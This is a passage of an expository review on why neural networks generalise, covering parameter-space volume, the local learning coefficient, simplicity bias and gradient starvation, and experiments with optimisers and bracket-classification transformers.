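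The two distributions were similar. A few tens of functions, the same ones in both distributions, accounted for 90% of the probability, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

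Training and Bayesian sampling did not agree perfectly. With one variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, which volumes cannot explain. The discrepancy was much larger when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Average error was 13.4% after training and 5.8% under Bayesian sampling.

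One explanation compares a function's volume in parameter space with its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. The two need not be equal. But if one function has $10^{20}$ times the volume of another, gradient descent could shift the odds between them by a factor of a thousand and still almost always find the larger one. With random labels, the volumes are less unequal, so such distortions matter more.

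A more basic limitation is that the 100 test images resembled the training images, so two networks counted as the same function could still have learned different algorithms and disagree on inputs where those algorithms give different outputs. The comparison shows that SGD and random sampling make similar choices on in-distribution inputs, where most of the probable functions were nearly correct anyway.

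### Training without gradients

Gradient descent might favour simple functions even if they occupy very little of parameter space, so finding that trained networks compute simple functions would not show that those functions have large volumes. A direct test is to replace gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits the data. The volume hypothesis predicts that the resulting networks will generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

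There is a good theoretical reason guess and check could work. If one weight setting in a million computes the target function, the search takes on average at most about a million tries, however many weights the network has. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this as choosing from an effective list of about a million candidates. A rule that is wrong on 5% of inputs has less than a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 270 random examples, so a few hundred examples should eliminate most of the bad candidates.

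An early experiment by Chiang and colleagues seemed to support the hypothesis, but Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the result to badly chosen starting weights. They gave small image networks 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. Those weights were so large that the loss became tiny as soon as a network fitted the data, and training nearly stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. Running SGD on networks found by guess and check made almost all of them more accurate on test images, even though they already fitted every training example.

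They also varied the shape of the networks. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under guess and check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Extra layers made guess and check worse and didn't help SGD, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture. These experiments used at most 32 training images, because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Coin tosses would match 32 binary labels about once in four billion tries.

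In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent is sometimes necessary. Their task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix, a table of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible because the matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The reconstruction is the product of the network's weight matrices. Gradient descent is known to do well on this task, but guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than one random draw that ignores the data. In a very wide network, the entries of a product of random weight matrices behave like independent random numbers, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest.

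Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as layers are added to networks with suitable scaling and no nonlinear operations. A product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single pattern, so nearly all of the volume belongs to simple solutions. Peleg and Hein saw no such benefit from depth, but they did not claim that extra layers are harmful in general.

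The amount of training data also matters. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and found that typical weights that fit the data often generalised about as well as those found by SGD, or better. Pakman and colleagues tested training sets of intermediate size. To go beyond what guessing can reach, they restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics that repeatedly flips a few weights and checks the network's accuracy on the training and test images. The algorithm keeps a volume estimate for each combination of training and test accuracy, and raises it with each visit. It is less likely to accept moves towards combinations with high estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative volumes. Some runs took more than three weeks.

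The table gives test accuracy for their basic network, which had about 76,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among settings of the weights that fit every training image.

| Images | Training set | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
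| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Random weights that fit the data did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, so the architecture supplies a useful bias. Gradient descent adds to this bias, and the accuracy gap between trained and random networks shrinks as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, but the gap must shrink anyway as both accuracies approach 100%. On the digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is too early to say that the optimiser stops mattering with enough data, especially as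 these networks are small and have unusual weights.

### The local learning coefficient

So far, a weight setting has either fitted the data or not. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also takes into account how fast the loss rises around a solution. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at the solution $w^*$. As *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) sets out, for small $\epsilon$ and up to a logarithmic factor,

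$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss stays below $\epsilon$ as long as $w$ is within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of zero, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, it is flatter near zero and $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of weights that keep the loss below it by a factor of 100 for $w^2$, but only 10 for $w^4$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. When the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$, but networks have many idle or redundant directions, so $\lambda$ can be much lower.

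After $n$ training examples, a Bayesian learner gives each weight setting a posterior weight proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss per example. The free energy $F_n$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight before normalisation, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large $n$,

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

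with natural logarithms. The first term is the total loss on the training data, and the second is a penalty for complexity. To see where the penalty comes from, note that a weight setting loses most of its posterior weight if its average loss is much more than $1/n$ above the minimum. Only a volume of about $V(1/n)$ still counts, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$. The full theorem, given in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), has a further term in $\log\log n$ and a remainder.

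Suppose two solutions fit 10,000 examples perfectly and have coefficients of 5 and 10. Their loss terms are equal, so their free energies differ by $5 \ln 10{,}000 \approx 46$. The simpler solution has more posterior weight by a factor of

$$e^{46.05} = 10{,}000^5 = 10^{20}$$

before any correction from the smaller terms. This advantage grows with more data, unlike the fixed difference in code length between two rules that never err, because more data make the tolerance stricter and the complex solution's region shrinks faster.

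A more complex solution can still have more posterior weight if it is more accurate, given enough data. Suppose its average loss is 0.001 lower per example. At $n = 10{,}000$, this lowers its free energy by only 10 units, against a complexity penalty of 46, so the simpler solution still has far more weight. The reduction grows in proportion to $n$ while the penalty grows only with $\log n$, and they are equal when $0.001n = 5 \ln n$, at about 54,500 examples. At 100,000 examples, the reduction is 100 units and the penalty is 58, so the complex solution has about $10^{18}$ times the posterior weight of the simpler one.

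Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network. The usual estimate, described in *Almost Bayesian* (2025), comes from sampling weights near the solution and measuring how much higher their loss is on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Big[\text{average } L_n(w) \text{ near } w^* - L_n(w^*)\Big]$$

With 10,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.0046 puts the estimated coefficient at 5. The theorem is about an ideal Bayesian learner, not gradient descent. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau and colleagues expect the coefficient to be useful outside the Bayesian setting, but say it is unknown whether its link with generalisation will hold there.

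### Two algorithms for one function

Any measure defined on functions, including volume, has the same value for two algorithms that compute the same function. The local learning coefficient can differ between them because it is defined at a particular point in parameter space.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) showed this for Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of computers. In the paper, a universal machine runs a program by reading its code from a tape, and it misreads each entry with some small probability. These probabilities are continuous, so they form a parameter space in which each ordinary program is a point with no errors. The geometry around that point depends on how misreadings affect the output. The loss rises with the square of the error rate if one misreading can make the answer wrong, but only with the fourth power if the program still gives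 the right answer after any single misreading, as in the flatter of the two valleys above.

Programs that correct their own errors can therefore have lower learning coefficients than fragile programs that compute the same function, and a Bayesian learner would then prefer them. Self-correction usually takes extra code, so the simplest program by this measure may not be the shortest. This answers the objection that a bias based on volume can never choose between algorithms, but it leaves open how strong the effect is in real networks and whether gradient descent follows it.

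### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volumes of parameter space around networks trained by gradient descent. They moved from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's outputs had changed by a set amount, and recorded the distance. They repeated this in many directions and combined the distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution from which initial weights are drawn.

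A few long, flat directions contribute almost all of the volume, and random directions nearly always miss them, so the plain method typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled flat directions more often, using information the optimiser already stores about each weight, and corrected for the uneven sampling. This gave larger and more accurate estimates, though they do not know how close these are to the true volume.

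For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated that random weights would land in the region around the trained network with a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The region's volume fell during training, as expected if the network was learning more complex behaviour. They also compared two image classifiers, one of them "poisoned" by training it to do badly on a set of extra images while still fitting its ordinary training data. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training but ended with the smaller one. The reversal came at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on new images also began to diverge sharply from its performance on the poison set.

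These results fit the idea that networks that generalise badly occupy less of parameter space, but they do not show that volume determines where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks. With the right kind of random noise, gradient descent would in principle sample from the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also does not match the posterior's probabilities within a single valley of the loss.

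In a valley with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$, a Bayesian posterior is ten times narrower along the steep $x$ direction than along the shallow $y$ direction. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies $x$ by $e^{-100t}$ and $y$ by $e^{-t}$ after time $t$. At $t = 0.1$, a cloud of starting points that was equally wide in both directions is about 20,000 times narrower along $x$, and the imbalance keeps growing.

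Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which gradient descent ends up in each valley with probability proportional to its volume but need not sample correctly within the valley. Testing this would require measuring the set of starting weights that lead to each valley, which they suggest as future work.

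## Simple solutions are learned first

The volume explanation compares solutions by how much of parameter space they occupy. Another explanation looks at the path training takes through that space. Gradient descent tends to build a solution piece by piece, and if the early pieces already fit the data, training may nearly stop before it builds anything complicated. On this account, the network learns a solution because training reaches it early, regardless of how much of parameter space it occupies.

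### One component at a time

The clearest case is a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operation. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives mathematically how it learns. The network can compute only linear functions, so its second layer doesn't expand what it can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

The smallest example has one weight in each layer, $a$ and $b$, so that an input $x$ gives the output $abx$. Let the correct output be $sx$, where $s$ is the strength of the relationship between input and output. With the loss $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$ and very small steps, gradient descent follows

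$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

in units of time that depend on the learning rate. The speed of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. From a small starting value $u_0$, the product reaches half its final value after a time of about

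$$t_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s}{u_0}$$

Apart from the logarithm, the wait is inversely proportional to $s$. If $u_0$ is one millionth, a relationship of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at $t = 6.9$ and one of strength 0.1 at $t = 57.6$. The weaker one takes about eight times as long, and the ratio approaches ten as $u_0$ shrinks. A network with a single weight $w$ follows $dw/dt = s - w$ and gets halfway at $t = 0.69$ for every value of $s$, so the longer wait for weak relationships comes from multiplying the layers together.

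With many inputs and outputs, the correlations between them split into components. Each component pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs and has its own strength. Saxe and colleagues showed that if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, then from certain starting weights, each component follows the equation for $u$ independently of the others. Simulations from small random weights stayed close to the curves this equation predicts. If two components have strengths 1 and 0.1, the strong one is 90% learned at $t = 8$, but the weak one does not reach 10% until $t = 47$. In between, the loss plateaus and the network behaves as if the weak component did not exist.

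A linear function's rank is the number of components it has, so the network passes through solutions of rank 1, rank 2 and so on, and in this sense moves from simple to complex. But each component has rank 1 by itself, and the network learns the stronger ones first. "Strong before weak" is not quite the same claim as "simple before complex", and some of the experiments below distinguish between the two.

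### Plateaus in nonlinear networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) argues that much of this picture carries over to other networks. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero to a narrow network that has reached its lowest possible loss can produce a saddle. The wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero, so training slows down near this point. A wide network can also behave like a narrow one for a long time, because two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one neuron.

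Training can therefore go from saddle to saddle, bringing one or a few new units into use each time. In this theory, a solution is simple if it needs few units. This means low rank for linear networks, few kinks in the function for ReLU networks (those built from $\max(0, z)$ neurons), and few attention heads for attention models. Attention heads are the parallel units that move information between positions in a sequence.

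Units come into use one at a time for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks the cause is unequal strengths in the data, while in a simplified form of attention it is chance differences between the starting weights, which growth magnifies. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this magnification with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the smaller one has reached only 0.083 when the larger one reaches 1. The theory predicts that making all the strengths equal should remove the later plateaus in linear networks but only shorten them in attention models, and simulations confirmed this.

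The theory also predicts that networks with large random starting weights generally learn smoothly rather than in stages. This complicates the experiment in which Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias by widening the spread of the starting weights, since the wider spread may also have disrupted stepwise learning. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that networks with tanh neurons go from saddle to saddle in general. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, a tanh network did follow the learning curves of linear networks, but they warned that this probably depended on the task.

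Proofs for deep networks are scarce. When the starting weights are tiny, training begins near a saddle point at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) analyses how training escapes this saddle. Along the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are almost rank 1, although the first few layers may not be. The paper conjectures that the network's complexity then rises in steps. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls the full training dynamics of deeper networks an open problem.

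Experiments on ordinary networks do show a progression from simple to complex, though by another measure of simplicity. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited photographs so that the distribution of values at each pixel matched that of a different class. A picture of a dog edited to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog to a person. But between roughly the 16th and the 4,096th training step, image classifiers tended to assign such pictures to the class that the pixel values came from. The effect peaked at about step 512, then faded as the networks began to rely on more complicated relationships between pixels. The Pythia language models went through a similar phase, in which they relied on the frequencies of single tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text) and pairs of tokens.

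### Gradient starvation

Learning order alone does not determine what the final network computes. Given enough time, the linear network above learns all of its components, because each unlearned component leaves an error that only learning it can remove. In classification, however, one feature may be enough to get every training label right.

With two classes, the usual loss for one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the network's margin, the amount by which its output favours the correct class. The gradient with respect to any weight contains the factor

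$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 when $m = 0$ and about 0.000045 when $m = 10$. If a simple feature has already raised the margin to 10 on every example, the gradient for any other feature is about 11,000 times weaker than at the start. Learning another feature would then barely reduce the loss, even though that feature is as informative as before.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. One of its experiments used photographs of cats and dogs, altered so that brightness indicated the class. The photographs still showed whiskers and body shapes, but test results on unaltered photographs showed that the network had not learned them.

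*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the fully trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is nearly linear in its weights, and a small penalty on large weights.

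In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just fit between the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did, because it holds back the dominant feature so that the other can still contribute.

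### A linear feature among slabs

The best-known demonstration of how extreme simplicity bias can be is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each determined the label completely. One feature was linear, with positive values for one class, negative values for the other, and a gap between them. The rest were "slabs", in which the classes alternate in bands along a line. Separating the classes takes one cut with the linear feature and four with a five-band slab. They measured simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, which they could count before training.

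To find out which features a network used, they scrambled one set at a time, replacing each feature's values with those from other, randomly chosen examples. The scrambled features still looked normal but no longer carried any information about the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs separated the classes, with 1.00 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the score to about 0.5, while scrambling all the slab features left it at 1.00, even with 249 slab features and only one linear one.

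When the linear feature was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs alone. Given a choice between a five-band feature and many seven-band ones, they used only the five-band feature, so relative simplicity determined which feature they used. The same pattern appeared in images with a handwritten digit at the top and a photograph of a vehicle at the bottom, where 0 was paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digits and ignored the vehicles, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other cue.

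A small calculation shows why the linear feature is learned first. Suppose it is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that a three-band feature is 0 for one class and +1 or −1, equally often, for the other. A ReLU neuron that takes the linear feature as input is active for all of one class and none of the other. A neuron that takes the three-band feature is active for half of one class and none of the other, so its correlation with the label is half as strong. While the weights are small, they grow exponentially at a rate proportional to this correlation. By the time the linear neuron's weights have grown a millionfold, the other neuron's have grown only a thousandfold. The linear neuron is then already reducing the loss, and starvation begins.

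Shah and colleagues proved that training uses only the linear feature in a case much like this one. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) dropped the requirement that a straight boundary can separate the classes. They found that when the initial weights are small, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions that do not depend on how many neurons the network has. In data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias became stronger late in training. Networks stopped midway may therefore have features that transfer better to new tasks, and experiments with the digit-and-vehicle images supported this.

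Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it predicts less accurately than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band slab still gave 100%. Networks trained on both reached about 95% accuracy on test data and used only the linear feature, even after a search for the best training settings. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the linear feature misclassified instead of learning a slab.

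This is hard to reconcile with the results of Marty and colleagues, whose networks stopped using an imperfect shortcut once the dataset was large enough. Shah and colleagues' datasets were large enough for networks to learn the slabs in isolation, but may have been too small to make them switch. Alternatively, starvation may have kept the networks from learning a rule that an ideal compressor would have chosen.

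### How the optimiser changes the bias

If the bias comes from the order of learning, a different rule for updating the weights should change it. If each step in the two-weight example uses only the sign of the gradient, both weights grow at a constant speed, so their product grows as $t^2$ and reaches $s$ at a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. A component ten times weaker then finishes about three times sooner, whereas under ordinary gradient descent it finishes ten times later.

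Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with gradient descent on data with one cluster for one class and two clusters for the other. It proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent aligns every neuron with the same axis and learns a straight boundary. A version of Adam without running averages learns a bent boundary, closer to the best possible one.

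They also tested both optimisers on tasks with a misleading simple feature. In one, a coloured patch matched the digit's class during training and the opposite class in the test. Another used images that combined a digit and a vehicle, and the digit matched the label only 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of these images, before and after the researchers retrained the last layer on balanced data. The last row is an artificial task on bits, in which a complex rule always gave the right label and a simple rule usually did.

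| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same, last layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Simple and complex rules on bits | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam did better every time, but 14.2% is still very poor. The jump after retraining suggests that the Adam networks contained much of the information about the vehicles but mostly did not use it. In the experiment with the two crescents, Adam made no difference. Vasudeva and colleagues do not recommend one optimiser over the other in general, and they note that simplicity bias can improve accuracy on data like the training set.

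Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole and rescales it so that all its components have roughly the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, report that the systems trained with it include DeepSeek-V4, a large language model. They analysed a simplified version of Muon and found that it avoids the saddles. In linear networks it learns all components at once, and in simplified attention it learns all heads at once. This speeds up training and removes the stepwise simplicity bias.

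In one experiment comparing SGD with Muon, each image of a handwritten digit also contained a single lit pixel whose position revealed the class. When the pixel was removed, networks trained with SGD read the digits better than networks trained with Muon if the pixel had been dim during training, but worse if it had been bright. One pixel is a much simpler clue than the shape of a digit by almost any measure, yet SGD favoured the shape when the pixel was dim. This would be expected if gradient descent learns strong features first, and is hard to explain if it learns the simplest features first.

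Muon did worse on tasks with a hidden common structure. In one, a linear network had to translate between seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. With SGD, the network learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35. With the simplified Muon, it learned the 14 pairings perfectly but failed on the rest. In another task, small transformers were trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had not been trained on, almost as well as in steps of 2. The one trained with Muon could not.

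These are toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD. Both facts limit what one can infer in either direction. Many classic results on simplicity bias, including most of the theory above, are about plain gradient descent, which developers don't use to train large language models.

### The low-hanging fruit argument

The parts that training learns first need not belong to a simple overall solution, although they did in the examples so far. The forum post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) argues that gradient descent is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes whatever change most easily reduces the loss. It should therefore tend to accumulate shallow heuristics that work in parallel, even when a simpler single algorithm could do the same job.

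Suppose two heuristics each need ten on-off settings to be correct, and each reduces the loss by itself. A unified algorithm can replace both with only 15 settings, but it has no effect on the loss until all 15 are correct. A learner that guesses settings and keeps any guess that reduces the loss needs about $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tries for each heuristic, or 2,048 in all. It needs about $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ tries to find the unified algorithm. The learner therefore finds the two heuristics 16 times faster, even though they require 20 settings in total rather than 15.

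*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines the "leap" of a function, which measures how far the function is from being learnable in small steps by gradient descent. With inputs of +1 and −1, the function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3, because all three inputs must be learned together. The paper conjectures that with $d$ inputs, training time grows roughly as $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, and proves a version of this for certain two-layer networks. For 100 inputs, the conjecture gives roughly 10,000 steps for the sum and a million for the product, even though the product is the shorter formula.

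The forum post also reports an experiment in which a network classified images that combined a handwritten digit with a background pattern, either of which gave the label. The two clues were designed to be about equally hard to learn, and the network learned both at similar rates. In Shah and colleagues' data, the networks learned one feature and ignored the others. The results probably differ because of how uneven the features were in difficulty and how much loss remained after the first was learned. If each clue independently settles 90% of cases, 10% of the loss remains for the second clue to reduce after the network has learned the first.

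Some evidence goes against a purely greedy picture. A network trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock used several parallel circuits. These often appeared in pairs or threes, whereas a simple greedy search should find them at unrelated times. The Muon experiments are a bigger problem for the argument. In those, SGD, the more stepwise learner, found the shared structure, while the optimiser that learned everything at once ended up with many special cases. But in the translation task, the shared solution could grow one component at a time, with each component reducing the loss. The low-hanging fruit argument applies only where learning part of the unified algorithm does not reduce the loss.

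### Telling the two explanations apart

The volume account predicts the opposite in the example with on-off settings. Random weights contain the unified algorithm with probability $2^{-15}$ and both heuristics with probability $2^{-20}$, so the unified algorithm has 32 times the volume. A learner that samples in proportion to volume should usually find the unified algorithm, while a greedy learner should usually find the heuristics.

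An experiment could test this on a real network. The task would need a compact algorithm that is useless until complete, and heuristics that each help a little and together fit all the training data. Maze solving might qualify, with a search procedure as the algorithm and local rules as the heuristics. Researchers would train many networks, draw random weights that fit the same data, and use separating inputs to find out which solution each network implements. If the random networks mostly contained the compact algorithm and the trained ones mostly contained the heuristics, the order of learning would have overridden volume. The random networks are essential to the comparison because heuristics can often be implemented in many ways, so they might have the larger volume as well as being learned first. Finding random weights that fit the data would be hard, as the guess-and-check experiments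 showed.

Changing the optimiser is an easier way to test whether volume decides which solution a network learns. Each solution has the same volume whether training uses SGD, Adam or Muon, so if volume decided the outcome, all three should usually learn the same solution. They did not in the translation and counting tasks, so volume alone cannot explain those results. Volume could still be the main factor where one solution has an overwhelmingly larger volume.

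## Experiments in which two algorithms fit equally well

Like the optimiser, depth, layer type, earlier training and chance can change which solution a network learns. Researchers have measured their effects using small tasks that two or more known solutions fit equally well. These solutions differ in how they process the same input, whereas those in the experiments with slabs and coloured digits differed in which features of the input they used.

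### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

A string of $n$ brackets has $o(j)$ opening and $c(j)$ closing brackets among its first $j$ symbols. The counting rule accepts the string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so that $o(n) = c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, so that $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$.

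| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | training |
| `(()(((` | reject | reject | training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | test only |

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets by a rule they could learn in two ways. One rule accepts strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other accepts strings whose brackets are correctly nested. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule gave a perfect score on the training data. The paper then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting, which a network that counts accepts and a network that checks nesting rejects.

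The networks had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers also varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, by using either none or one of two strengths. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training.

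| Layers | Networks | Accepted every test string | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

One-layer networks never learned nesting, probably because checking it takes two steps, while comparing totals takes one. The first step is to compute the running count at every position, and the second is to look for a negative count. Two-layer networks tended most towards nesting and three-layer networks varied enormously, so extra depth did not steadily favour it. The number of attention heads had no detectable effect.

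Weight decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers, but nesting in networks with two. This is hard to explain with any fixed ranking of the rules. Nesting includes the counting test and adds another, so it should take more code in almost any language. If weight decay pushed networks towards the rule with less code, it would favour counting at every depth. Perhaps the rule that needs the smaller weights changes with depth, or perhaps weight decay alters training in some other way.

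With all settings fixed, networks that differed only in their random starting weights, or only in the random order of their data, could also differ by more than 90 percentage points in the share of test strings they rejected. The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings, so none had learned to count.

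The researchers describe rule-following as falling into distinct categories, because the networks' answers on the test strings formed separate clusters when plotted. The categories seem less distinct in the table, where most two- and three-layer networks fell between the last two columns and only three of the 270 networks rejected every test string.

### A third rule

The plot showed a third cluster besides counting and nesting, containing 18 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. On the test strings, these networks accepted every string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They cannot have relied on this heuristic alone in training, because it would have accepted all the correct strings but also half of the incorrect ones.

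The researchers suggest that the network learns the heuristic early in training and later learns to suppress it on familiar strings, but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, weight decay would gradually remove the heuristic, which is consistent with its absence from every network trained with weight decay. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting also seem to have used the heuristic on the test strings earlier in training.

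The same behaviour can be described more simply, without suppression. Suppose a network accepts a string only if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one, so that it counts brackets but checks the nesting only at the first position. Every correct training string meets both conditions and every incorrect one fails the first, so this rule classifies all the training strings correctly. The test strings all have equal counts, so the rule's output on them depends only on the first bracket. The researchers set out to compare two rules, but this unplanned third rule also fits all the training data.

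### Forming questions

The second task in the study was to turn an English statement into a question. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" One rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. Another moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the auxiliary of the main clause.

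The two rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The researchers examined 79 six-layer transformers that differed essentially only in the random seed. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but on sentences like this one, one group mostly moved the first auxiliary and the other mostly moved the main one.

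### Predicting the rule from attention

The researchers examined how the networks' attention heads weighted positions in the input to see whether they could tell the groups apart without the test data. In the bracket task, they used only familiar strings and searched for heads whose attention separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions.

Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject more than half of the test strings, but only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had one. Depth, width and weight decay together predicted the rule even better, as long as the predictor had been trained on other networks with the same settings. When it had not been trained on a given combination of depth and weight decay, those settings were almost useless for predicting the rule, but the attention heads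 still helped.

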